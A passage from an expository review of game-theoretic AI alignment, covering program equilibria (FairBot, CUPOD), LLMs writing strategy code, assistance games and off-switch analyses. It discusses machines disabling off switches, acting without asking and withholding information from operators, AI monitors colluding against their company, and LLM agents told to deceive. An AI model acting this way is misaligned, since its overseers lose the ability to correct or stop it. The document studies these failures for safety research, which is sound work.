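The oracle's random answers do not change the probability that the new program outputs 1. For example, the original program might output 1 with probability exactly one half. If the oracle's first answer is yes, the new program outputs 1 with probability one half on the first toss, and otherwise it outputs 0 on a later toss because all later answers are no. If the first answer is no, it outputs 0 with probability one half on the first toss, and otherwise it outputs 1 on a later toss because all later answers are yes. It outputs 1 half the time in both cases.

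Eisenstat also proves the ubiquitous version, using the fact that a program can refer to its own code. A true FairBot therefore exists among programs with a reflective oracle. Garrabrant thinks this framework may have all the benefits of the space in the original problem except simplicity. Eisenstat also derives Brouwer's theorem from the result, but acknowledges that the proof is circular because obtaining the oracle requires Kakutani's theorem.

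However, no ordinary program can serve as a reflective oracle. If one could, agents could compute the whole table of policies, and the diagonal argument would apply again. The framework defines what ideal agents would do when they reason about one another, much as AIXI defines what an ideal agent would do alone.

Bauer and Hanson reached a similar result without discussing agents. They construct a mathematical universe with a weaker logic, in which a statement need not be either true or false. There, the whole numbers map onto the space of all sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. If we read each whole number as an agent and each sequence as its policy towards agents 0, 1, 2 and so on, every policy belongs to some agent. Brouwer's theorem then follows from Lawvere's in a few lines. The circle still fails in this universe, because rotations have no fixed points there either. Like Eisenstat's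 result, the construction relies on a relative of Kakutani's theorem. It does not answer Garrabrant's question, which concerns ordinary topological spaces.

### What a designer can use

This work is useful to designers of machines that predict one another because it provides a consistency condition. A rule such as "do what the other machine would do to you" defines behaviour only if the resulting equations have a solution. If each machine's output is a probability that varies continuously with the others' probabilities, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one solution. If the outputs are headings, or choices made without randomization, there may be no solution, so the designer should check for one before relying on the rule.

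A solution is not necessarily a good one. Suppose the two drones in the corridor give way with probabilities $a$ and $b$, and each sets its probability to one minus the other's. Every pair with $a+b=1$ is then consistent. If one drone always gives way and the other never does, they never block each other. If both give way half the time and choose independently, neither gives way in a quarter of their meetings. Both arrangements satisfy the drones' rules, so the designer needs a separate convention to select the safe one.

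Szymik's example shows that a slight update to how one machine responds can remove the solution everyone was using and leave only a distant one. Testing the old version thoroughly would not reveal this risk.

The theorems concern which policies can coexist. They contain nothing about human values and don't provide a procedure for alignment. A space with an agent for every continuous policy includes agents with disastrous policies, and the argument that produces a FairBot produces an UnfairBot just as easily. The proofs also don't provide a practical way to build either one, which would require programs that can establish facts about each other's source code in a finite time.

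## Programs that read each other's source code

In open-source game theory, each player submits a program, each program receives the other's source code as input, and then both choose. The usual test is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
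| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so players who can't see each other's code both defect and get 1. When the programs can read each other's code, a player who switches to a defecting program may lose the other's cooperation. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

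### Cooperating with a copy

The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that players who submit programs that compare source code can reach any feasible payoffs in which nobody gets less than they could secure with everyone else working against them.

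CliqueBot is brittle. If someone adds a comment to one copy, the two programs defect against each other. Two companies that wrote the same policy in different programming languages would also get a payoff of 1 each. A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent is written.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, using a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If the system proves only true statements about programs, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because the opponent does cooperate whenever FairBot has proved that it will.

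It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Each seems to wait for the other to move first, which suggests that both searches fail and both programs defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and every one of them at first gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument. Two FairBots cooperate, as Bárász, Christiano and colleagues proved in 2014 using Löb's theorem. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ has a proof in the system" and $\vdash\varphi$ for our own claim, from outside, that it has one. Löb's theorem is then

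$$\text{if }\ \vdash(\Box\varphi\to\varphi),\ \text{ then }\ \vdash\varphi.$$

Let $\varphi$ be "both FairBots cooperate". If $\varphi$ has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and so will cooperate itself, which makes $\varphi$ true. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ and, by Löb's theorem, $\varphi$. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

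The theorem itself rests on a self-referential sentence $\psi$, which is equivalent to "if $\psi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$". The system reasons as follows:

1. Suppose $\psi$ has a proof. Then "if $\psi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$" has one too.
2. One can check the proof of $\psi$ step by step, so "$\psi$ has a proof" also has a proof.
3. Together these give a proof of $\varphi$, and by assumption $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, so $\varphi$ is true.
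4. We have shown that if $\psi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$. That is $\psi$, so $\psi$ now has a proof, and $\varphi$ follows.

The topological FairBot could either cooperate or defect against its own copy, but this argument shows that the proof-searching version must cooperate. The same kind of argument can also lead to defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) considers a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the same theorem there is such a proof.

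A causal decision theorist might object that FairBot should defect at the last moment, because if the two programs run in separate rooms, one program's output doesn't affect the other's. Critch replies that this is the same mistake as in Newcomb's problem: no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it, so the extra payoff was never available.

### How long a proof has to be

FairBot as described might search forever. Critch's version, FairBot$_k$, considers only proofs of at most $k$ characters and defects if none of them works. When $k$ is too small for any useful proof, two copies defect. To show that they cooperate when $k$ is large, Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Write $\Box_k$ for "has a proof of at most $k$ characters", and let $p(k)$ be a statement about programs with that limit. If

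$$\vdash\forall k\,\big(\Box_k\,p(k)\to p(k)\big),$$

then there is a threshold $\hat k$ such that $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters whenever $k>\hat k$. Critch also extended the result to pairs of different programs, as long as each cooperates on finding a short enough proof that the other will.

The theorem guarantees that $\hat k$ exists but doesn't give its size. Much of the difficulty comes from step 2 of Löb's argument, where a proof that another proof exists can be longer than the original. Critch thought it reasonable to expect its length to grow only in proportion to the original's. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for a version of Peano arithmetic. That bound is enough for the theorem, because step 2 applies only to proofs far shorter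 than $k$, but they don't compute $\hat k$ either.

Levine asks, as an open problem, how many symbols the shortest proof of $P$ might need if a system proves $\Box P\to P$ in $k$ symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would let an engineer calculate a proof-search limit large enough for the programs to cooperate, whereas the theorem currently shows only that some limit is enough. While checking this problem in July 2026, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof, and Critch corrected one of the theorem's hypotheses.

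Some cooperative opponents may be even harder for FairBot to recognize. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent's code is CUPOD's. It cooperates with FairBot$_k$ only because its search for such a proof fails. FairBot$_k$ cooperates in return only if it can prove, within $k$ symbols, that this search fails. Showing that it can would settle an open problem about how briefly a formal system can prove that it contains no short contradiction. FairBot may therefore defect against a program that cooperates with it.

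### Running the opponent instead

A more practical weakness of proof search is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network's output. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run their opponent's code instead. They start from a program Oesterheld proposed in 2019. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, it cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's action.

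When two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each program in this chain stops it with probability $\varepsilon$, so

$$P(\text{at least } n \text{ simulations})=(1-\varepsilon)^n,\qquad \mathbb E[\text{simulations}]=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, each player runs 19 simulations on average, and the probability of 100 or more is about 0.6%. The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating, and each program above it copies the one below, so they all cooperate.

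Cooperating is also the best reply. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability $q$. The simulating program then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q$, and with Critch's payoffs the opponent expects

$$1+2\big(\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q\big)-q=1+2\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,q.$$

The opponent's expected payoff rises with $q$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one half. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, an opponent that always defects gets 1.1 on average and one that always cooperates gets 2. Unlike FairBot, the simulating program can be exploited, but only 5% of the time.

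The simple version fails with three players. Each program that doesn't stop simulates two others, so each simulation starts $2-2\varepsilon$ new ones on average. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ that is 1.9, and the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below $\varepsilon$, then simulates the others with the start of the sequence removed. The simulated programs get a smaller count, so the nesting can't go deeper than the original count. With shared randomness, such programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than the others could hold them to. Simulation without shared randomness can't reproduce all of Tennenholtz's equilibria.

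### A machine-checked library

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong by hand, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean 4, a language in which a small program, the kernel, checks every proof. An earlier workshop version, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), covered nine programs, and its automated pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 theorems about how the programs play each other. The later library has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language-model agents wrote most of it over about two months, but the researchers designed the definitions. To trust the results, a reader has to check ten of these definitions and the logic library they build on. The theorems establish what the programs would do without anyone running them, since searching every proof up to a useful length would take too long.

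One of these theorems settles what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD, which Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code gives CUPOD. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues chose, the same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length. One program's search therefore succeeds exactly when the other's does, which means they take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect and CUPOD must cooperate, whatever the limit $k$.

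The work also corrected a claim by Critch, Dennis and Russell about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but it defects against everyone once its proof limit is large enough. A proof that the program defects would also prove the statement, because the "if" part would be false, and proving the statement makes the program defect. By Löb's theorem, the program can therefore prove that it defects. The agent that took \$5 instead of \$10 did so because of the same kind of proof.

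### Language models as players

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write such programs. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code, so it was following the programs' logic and not just recognizing "Tit for Tat" from its label.

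They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play each other. Each match had ten stages, and after each stage the models could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some models to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't do much better than them. In simulated evolution based on the average payoffs, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the models told only to maximize their payoff took over the population.

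This is good evidence that models can reason about strategic code, and the models tested were much less capable than today's. It is weaker evidence for program equilibrium, because each program played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and could reward and punish its opponent without reading any code. The models' programs mostly came to do this. They inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, ending up close to Tit for Tat. A one-shot game would test the theory more directly.

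### Commitment and collusion

Programs that read each other's source code are attractive for alignment because they could make credible commitments. People bind themselves with contracts, treaties and audits, which are costly and imperfect. An artificial agent could instead show its code to another agent, which could verify that the first will keep its side of a bargain. This might let agents that act for different companies or governments avoid conflicts that none of their principals want.

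Commitment alone doesn't determine which bargain to strike, and the parties may disagree about what would happen without one. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a commitment that leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have played. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, where each player dares or swerves. If both dare, they get −9 each. If both swerve, they get 3 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, but never would, because this gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper first, and commit to real actions and side payments that turn each payoff $v$ into $0.5v+2.5$. If both write "dare", each now gets −2 instead of −9,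 and neither player does worse than before under any combination of dare and swerve. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change the players' incentives, so each should write down what they would otherwise have done, and they needn't agree on who would have swerved. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé use programs that compute their default actions and "renegotiate" if the result is wasteful. Players may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing side payments made improvements much more common in random games, but also tended to make bargaining over them harder.

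The same ability is dangerous when people rely on agents *not* to cooperate. Suppose a company has two AI systems check each other's work and rewards each for reporting the other's misconduct. If both would rather that neither reported, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation is collusion against the company. Duclaux and colleagues point to the Hugging Face incident, in which some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. It isn't clear that this is an example, though, because agents that share a goal face no dilemma.

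Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much agents need to know about each other before they collude. They took eight programs, including FairBot and CUPOD, and gave each one only a noisy signal of which program it faced. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it knew their identity. The researchers simulated populations in which successful programs became more common. With a required probability of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every population ended in mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, and in full cooperation when it removed 48%. With a required probability of 0.5, the switch came at 14%. The exact figures depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about failed searches, which remain an open question. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led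 to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues expect language models to show a similar pattern but haven't tested any.

They also prove that reading code makes no difference if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. The only stable outcomes in which players don't randomize are then those of the original game. A company that wants its agent's commitments believed has to rule out such swaps, for instance by proving that the code it showed is the code it runs. A company that uses one agent to monitor another would want to keep the two from verifying each other's code, since that could help them collude. Preventing collusion may be difficult if both run on the same base model, because each then has a fair idea of how the other behaves before reading any code.

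## Assistance games between a human and a machine

A person has no source code for a machine to read, so a machine that is meant to serve someone has to learn what that person wants from what they do and say. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning for this. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning would learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to bring that person coffee. This is easy to fix. The second is that the method assumes people behave as if the machine were not there, and someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare beans are.

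### A payoff that only one player knows

Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human $H$ and a machine $M$. It consists of:

- a set of world states $s$, which both players see;
- a set of actions for each player, $a^H$ and $a^M$;
- a rule $T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^M)$ for how the actions change the state;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible parameters $\theta$, which describe what the human wants;
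- a payoff $r(s,a^H,a^M;\theta)$, which both players receive;
- a prior $P_0(s,\theta)$ over the starting state and the parameter, which both players know;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, which reduces the weight of later payoffs.

Only the human learns the true $\theta$. At each step both players act, and each sees what the other did. The human teaches and the machine asks questions when doing so raises the payoff they share, not because the definition requires it.

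In one example, the human and the machine make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human makes two items, then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so the human slightly prefers staples. If the machine weren't watching, the human would make two staples. A machine that sees two staples and assumes the human simply chose the most valuable items concludes that $\theta$ is below one half and makes 90 staples, for a total payoff of 46.9. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples, the machine concludes that the two kinds are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, raising the total by about 4 to 51.

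Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a partially observable decision process for a single agent, and that the machine needs to remember only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. The result describes what the players could achieve if they agreed on their policies before the human learned $\theta$. Real users make no such agreement, so the machine must make its own assumptions about how people act, and $\theta$ is again unidentifiable if those assumptions are in doubt.

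### The off switch with numbers

The drone that had an off switch disconnected its receiver because its utility function gave the operator's decision no value as information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine for which the decision is informative. Suppose the drone is considering a shortcut over a school field. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the operator approving, in which case the shortcut is worth 40, and 0.3 to the operator objecting, in which case it is worth −60. The drone can take the shortcut, switch itself off, or propose the shortcut and wait for the operator's decision.

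| The drone's choice | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch and fly the shortcut | 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Propose the shortcut and wait | 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 | 28 |

An operator who knows the value $U$ of the shortcut allows it only if $U$ is positive, so waiting keeps the gain and removes the loss. In general, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

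$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb E[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \ \mathbb E[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\},$$

which here is the smaller of 28 and 18. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either way.

Now suppose the operator makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth

$$0.7\,(1-e)\times40-0.3\,e\times60=28-46e,$$

which falls below the 10 from acting when $e$ exceeds about 0.39. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model, in which people err less when more is at stake. The operator allows the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and a higher $\beta$ means a less reliable operator. With $\beta=20$, the operator blocks a good shortcut 12% of the time and allows a bad one 5% of the time, so waiting is worth 23.8. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*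 (2017) solves the game for any belief the machine might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the best choice depends on only five statistics.

The result rests on several assumptions, and most of the later literature consists of removing one of them:

- The machine's payoff is the human's payoff.
- The machine's prior gives real weight to the possibility that the action is bad.
- The human's decision depends on the value of the action. If the switch went off at random, like a lightning strike, waiting would be worth only a fraction of the 10 from acting.
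- The human knows everything relevant that the machine knows.
- Waiting is free. If the delay cost more than 18, the drone would fly the shortcut without asking.
- The machine has no other way to learn what the human wants.

Even in this model, deference is not always desirable. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is fairly clear and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Designers who make it more uncertain than that strengthen its incentive to defer but make it less useful, and the loss in usefulness is steeper when the machine has more actions to choose from.

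### A machine with the wrong prior

Suppose the drone's designers set the probability of an objection at 0.03 when it should have been 0.3. The drone then calculates that flying the shortcut is worth 37 and waiting is worth $38.8-40.6e$. It will wait only if the operator errs less than about 4.4% of the time, compared with 39% under the correct prior. If the operator errs 10% of the time, the drone disables its switch and gets 10 on average, whereas it would have averaged 23.4 by waiting.

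Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which the error is in the payoff function. A machine chooses between a safe step worth 1 and a risky step worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the machine calculates the risky step's worth as $2+52\theta$. The faulty machine takes the risky step whatever the human recommends. In the 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, the payoff is −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average payoff, which outweighs the gains from all the other cases.

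Adding an off switch does not help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey it, because the faulty machine is sure that continuing is better. If engineers hard-wire the machine to stop on command, the human can recommend the safe step and press the switch if the machine does anything else, which gives an average payoff of 0.9. But if the machine can find a route on which the switch does not work, the loss returns. Carey also considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a machine with the correct payoff function shuts down and does nothing useful. If the reward exactly compensates the machine for what it gives up, any small benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the machine avoid it.

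A defender can reply that the designers should have given the machine a prior that allowed for a sign error. Carey answers that reasoning over every possible world and payoff function is intractable, so real systems will use approximations, which can also contain mistakes. People want an off switch for when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on the entire prior being right. Carey would rather it depend on one small module that engineers can verify. This objection is hard to answer within the framework, because the theorem about waiting assumes that the prior contains no such mistake.

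### Learning elsewhere, then deciding

Another objection applies even to a machine whose prior is correct. Suppose the drone can predict from the operator's old messages, with 95% accuracy, whether the operator would object to the shortcut. The operator is wrong 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 23.4.

If the messages suggest approval, the probability that the shortcut is good rises to 0.98. Flying it is then worth 37.8, and asking first is worth 35.1. If they suggest an objection, the probability falls to 0.11. Asking is then worth −1.4 because the operator might wrongly say yes, so the drone does better by switching itself off. In both cases, the drone does better without asking the operator. Reading the messages and acting on them gets it 25.7 on average.

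Alignment theorists call this the problem of fully updated deference. The machine defers because it is uncertain, so it no longer has reason to once it has learned what it can from other sources. Some uncertainty may remain, but the human's decision no longer reduces it enough to outweigh the human's mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in the conclusion of *The Off-Switch Game* that a machine with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture". The problem arises only if the operator can make mistakes. If the operator never erred, waiting would be worth 28, and reading messages could at best match that.

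Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that people should not want perfect obedience, because a machine that infers what a fallible person really wants can serve them better than one that follows orders. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this disobedience is a feature, as Milli's group held, or a bug, as Carey held. The two positions are compatible. A machine that overrides people helps them if its model of them is accurate but does not protect them if the model is wrong, and the machine and the operator may both be unable to tell whether it is accurate.

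### When the machine knows something the human does not

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In their example, someone wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

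| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. The person refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So even when the person is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's payoff, the best plan is for the assistant to act without asking half the time.

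The assistant could fix this by telling the person which code it has. The person could then make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can report everything it observes, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers. The same is true if the human already knows everything the assistant knows.

Between these extremes, partial remedies can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always asks when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human can see the full number, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant asks about only one of its two kinds of code. The pair can now run the code in every case except the one with a payoff of −5, but only if the assistant acts on the other kind of code without asking. Telling the assistant less can also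 make it defer less. In another example, the assistant goes from always asking to almost never asking when it can send one additional message.

With optimal play, giving either side more information never lowers the payoff. But it can change whether the machine defers to the human, so a designer cannot assume that more information makes the machine easier to stop. People also may not play optimally. If the human ignores what the machine's question reveals, giving the human more information can lower the payoff, so the machine has a reason to keep the human less informed.

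Economists study a version of this problem in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, draws on that work to argue that differences in information can cause misalignment even when the machine's objective is exactly right.

### Solving the game at scale

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games. In the original reduction to a single-agent problem, each move specifies what the human would do for every possible $\theta$. With five human actions and ten possible parameters, there are $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, possible moves at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the human knows $\theta$.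 Their method also works for humans who are not fully rational.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved a far larger game, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft. Only the human sees the plan for the house. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

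A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. It adapts AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching ahead through possible moves. That search requires the result and value of each move, and here both depend on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore also trains its network to predict the plan and the human's next action, and uses those predictions in the search.

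They tested the assistants with a simulated human on houses that were not in the training data:

| Assistant | Blocks the human placed or removed | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | |
| PPO | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best of several modified versions | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |

One of the modifications to PPO was to reward the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the human from building.

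Simulated humans that assumed nearly optimal play predicted real people's actions poorly. The best ones combined search with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. Real people who built houses with the resulting assistant rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. The assistant trained with simulated humans also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

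This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while uncertain about an enormous range of goals. It provides no evidence about shutdown, because the game has no off switch. The house-building task also avoids misspecification, because the hidden plan determines exactly what every block is worth.

### How much communication agreement takes

Assistance games assume that the human and the machine start from the same prior. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) drops this assumption and asks how much the parties must tell each other to reach agreement. The model has $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, and $M$ tasks. Each task has up to $D$ possible states and a function that gives each state a value between 0 and 1. The agents take turns announcing the value they expect, and each announcement lets the others rule out some states. They have agreed when,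 with probability at least $1-\delta$, their expectations for every task differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

Scott Aaronson had shown that two agents with a common prior need a number of messages of order $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, however many states there are. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, that is about 1,000. Nayebi proves that without a common prior, ideal reasoners can agree after a number of messages of order

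$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

The first term is the communication needed to reach a common prior, and it can be enormous. If it takes 100 yes-or-no facts to describe a task, $D$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The bound becomes exponentially worse when the agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy.

An upper bound shows only that a certain number of messages is enough. Nayebi also gives a lower bound: for some tasks, any method of communicating needs at least on the order of

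$$MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. The bound does not contain $D$, so it does not establish that a large task must be slow to agree on. It does imply that the cost grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks, which seems right when the tasks are unrelated, since what the agents say about one task is no help with another.

The factor $N^2$ looks doubtful. In Nayebi's example, each agent holds a number and all of them must estimate the total. Nayebi proves that any two agents must exchange about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, then multiplies by the number of pairs. But one message can carry information for many pairs. The agents could stand in a line, pass a rounded running total from one end to the other, and send the result back. This takes $2(N-1)$ messages, and the length of each grows only logarithmically with $N$. To agree to within 0.01, a hundred agents would need fewer than 4,000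 bits, while adding up the bits for each pair gives nearly 33,000.

Nayebi concludes that designers should try to align a machine with a small set of human values rather than all of them. This advice depends only on the weaker claim that alignment takes more work as the number of tasks grows.

### Safety scores in strict order

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes such a set. A *corrigible* machine is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. In the standard definition, from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, it shuts down when asked, does not prevent people from asking, does not seek its own shutdown, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal. Nayebi gives the machine five separate scores, in order of priority:

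1. *Deference*: 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or for shutting itself down.
2. *Access to the switch*: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness*: 1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution*: a penalty for actions that change which other goals remain achievable.
5. *The task*: the ordinary payoff, which never exceeds some bound $B$ in size.

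The machine maximizes a weighted sum of these, with weights $\alpha_1>\alpha_2>\dots>\alpha_5$ far enough apart that a score with a smaller weight can never outweigh one with a larger weight. For example, $\alpha_1$ must exceed $\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$.

For the drone and its shortcut, $B$ is 60. If every irreversible action lowers the caution score by at least 0.5, the weights 450, 270, 260, 250 and 1 satisfy the conditions. If the drone flies the shortcut without permission, it loses 900 points of deference. It could gain at most 520 + 250 + 120 = 890 points from truthfulness, caution and the task together, so it waits.

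Nayebi proves that in a single round, such a machine always waits for approval, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. Unlike the drone in the original off-switch game, it waits even if it is certain that the shortcut is good or has a low opinion of the operator. Unlike Thornley's agents, which lack a preference between shorter and longer lives, it prefers to wait. It also waits regardless of what the human knows. In the file-deletion game, the assistant would always ask, which gives an average payoff of 1 if it cannot describe its code and 2 if it can. Corrigibility does not by itself make a machine beneficial, so Nayebi also assumes that the human switches it off whenever shutdown has the higher expected payoff.

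A second theorem covers a machine that has learned its scores imperfectly. It shows that the machine's probability of misbehaving in a single round is at most a constant times the error in its scores and planning. The paper's abstract describes the error in the scores as a mean squared error, which engineers can estimate from test data. But the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error over all possible histories, which is a much stronger condition. A model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in the one situation where it matters, as Carey's sign error illustrates.

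The theorem for many rounds, which also covers copies that the machine creates, is much weaker than it looks and provides little assurance about a machine that makes long-term plans. One of its conditions requires the safety margins to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the largest total score possible in one round. The smallest margin is less than $\alpha_4$, and the required gaps make $B_{\max}$ more than $4.5\,\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 0.1, so the machine must value the next round less than a tenth as much as the present one. Increasing weights such as $\alpha_4$ does not help, because both sides of the condition grow together. With $\gamma$ that low, the upper bound on the probability of misbehaviour over ten rounds also contains a factor of more than a billion.

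### What an inspector can decide

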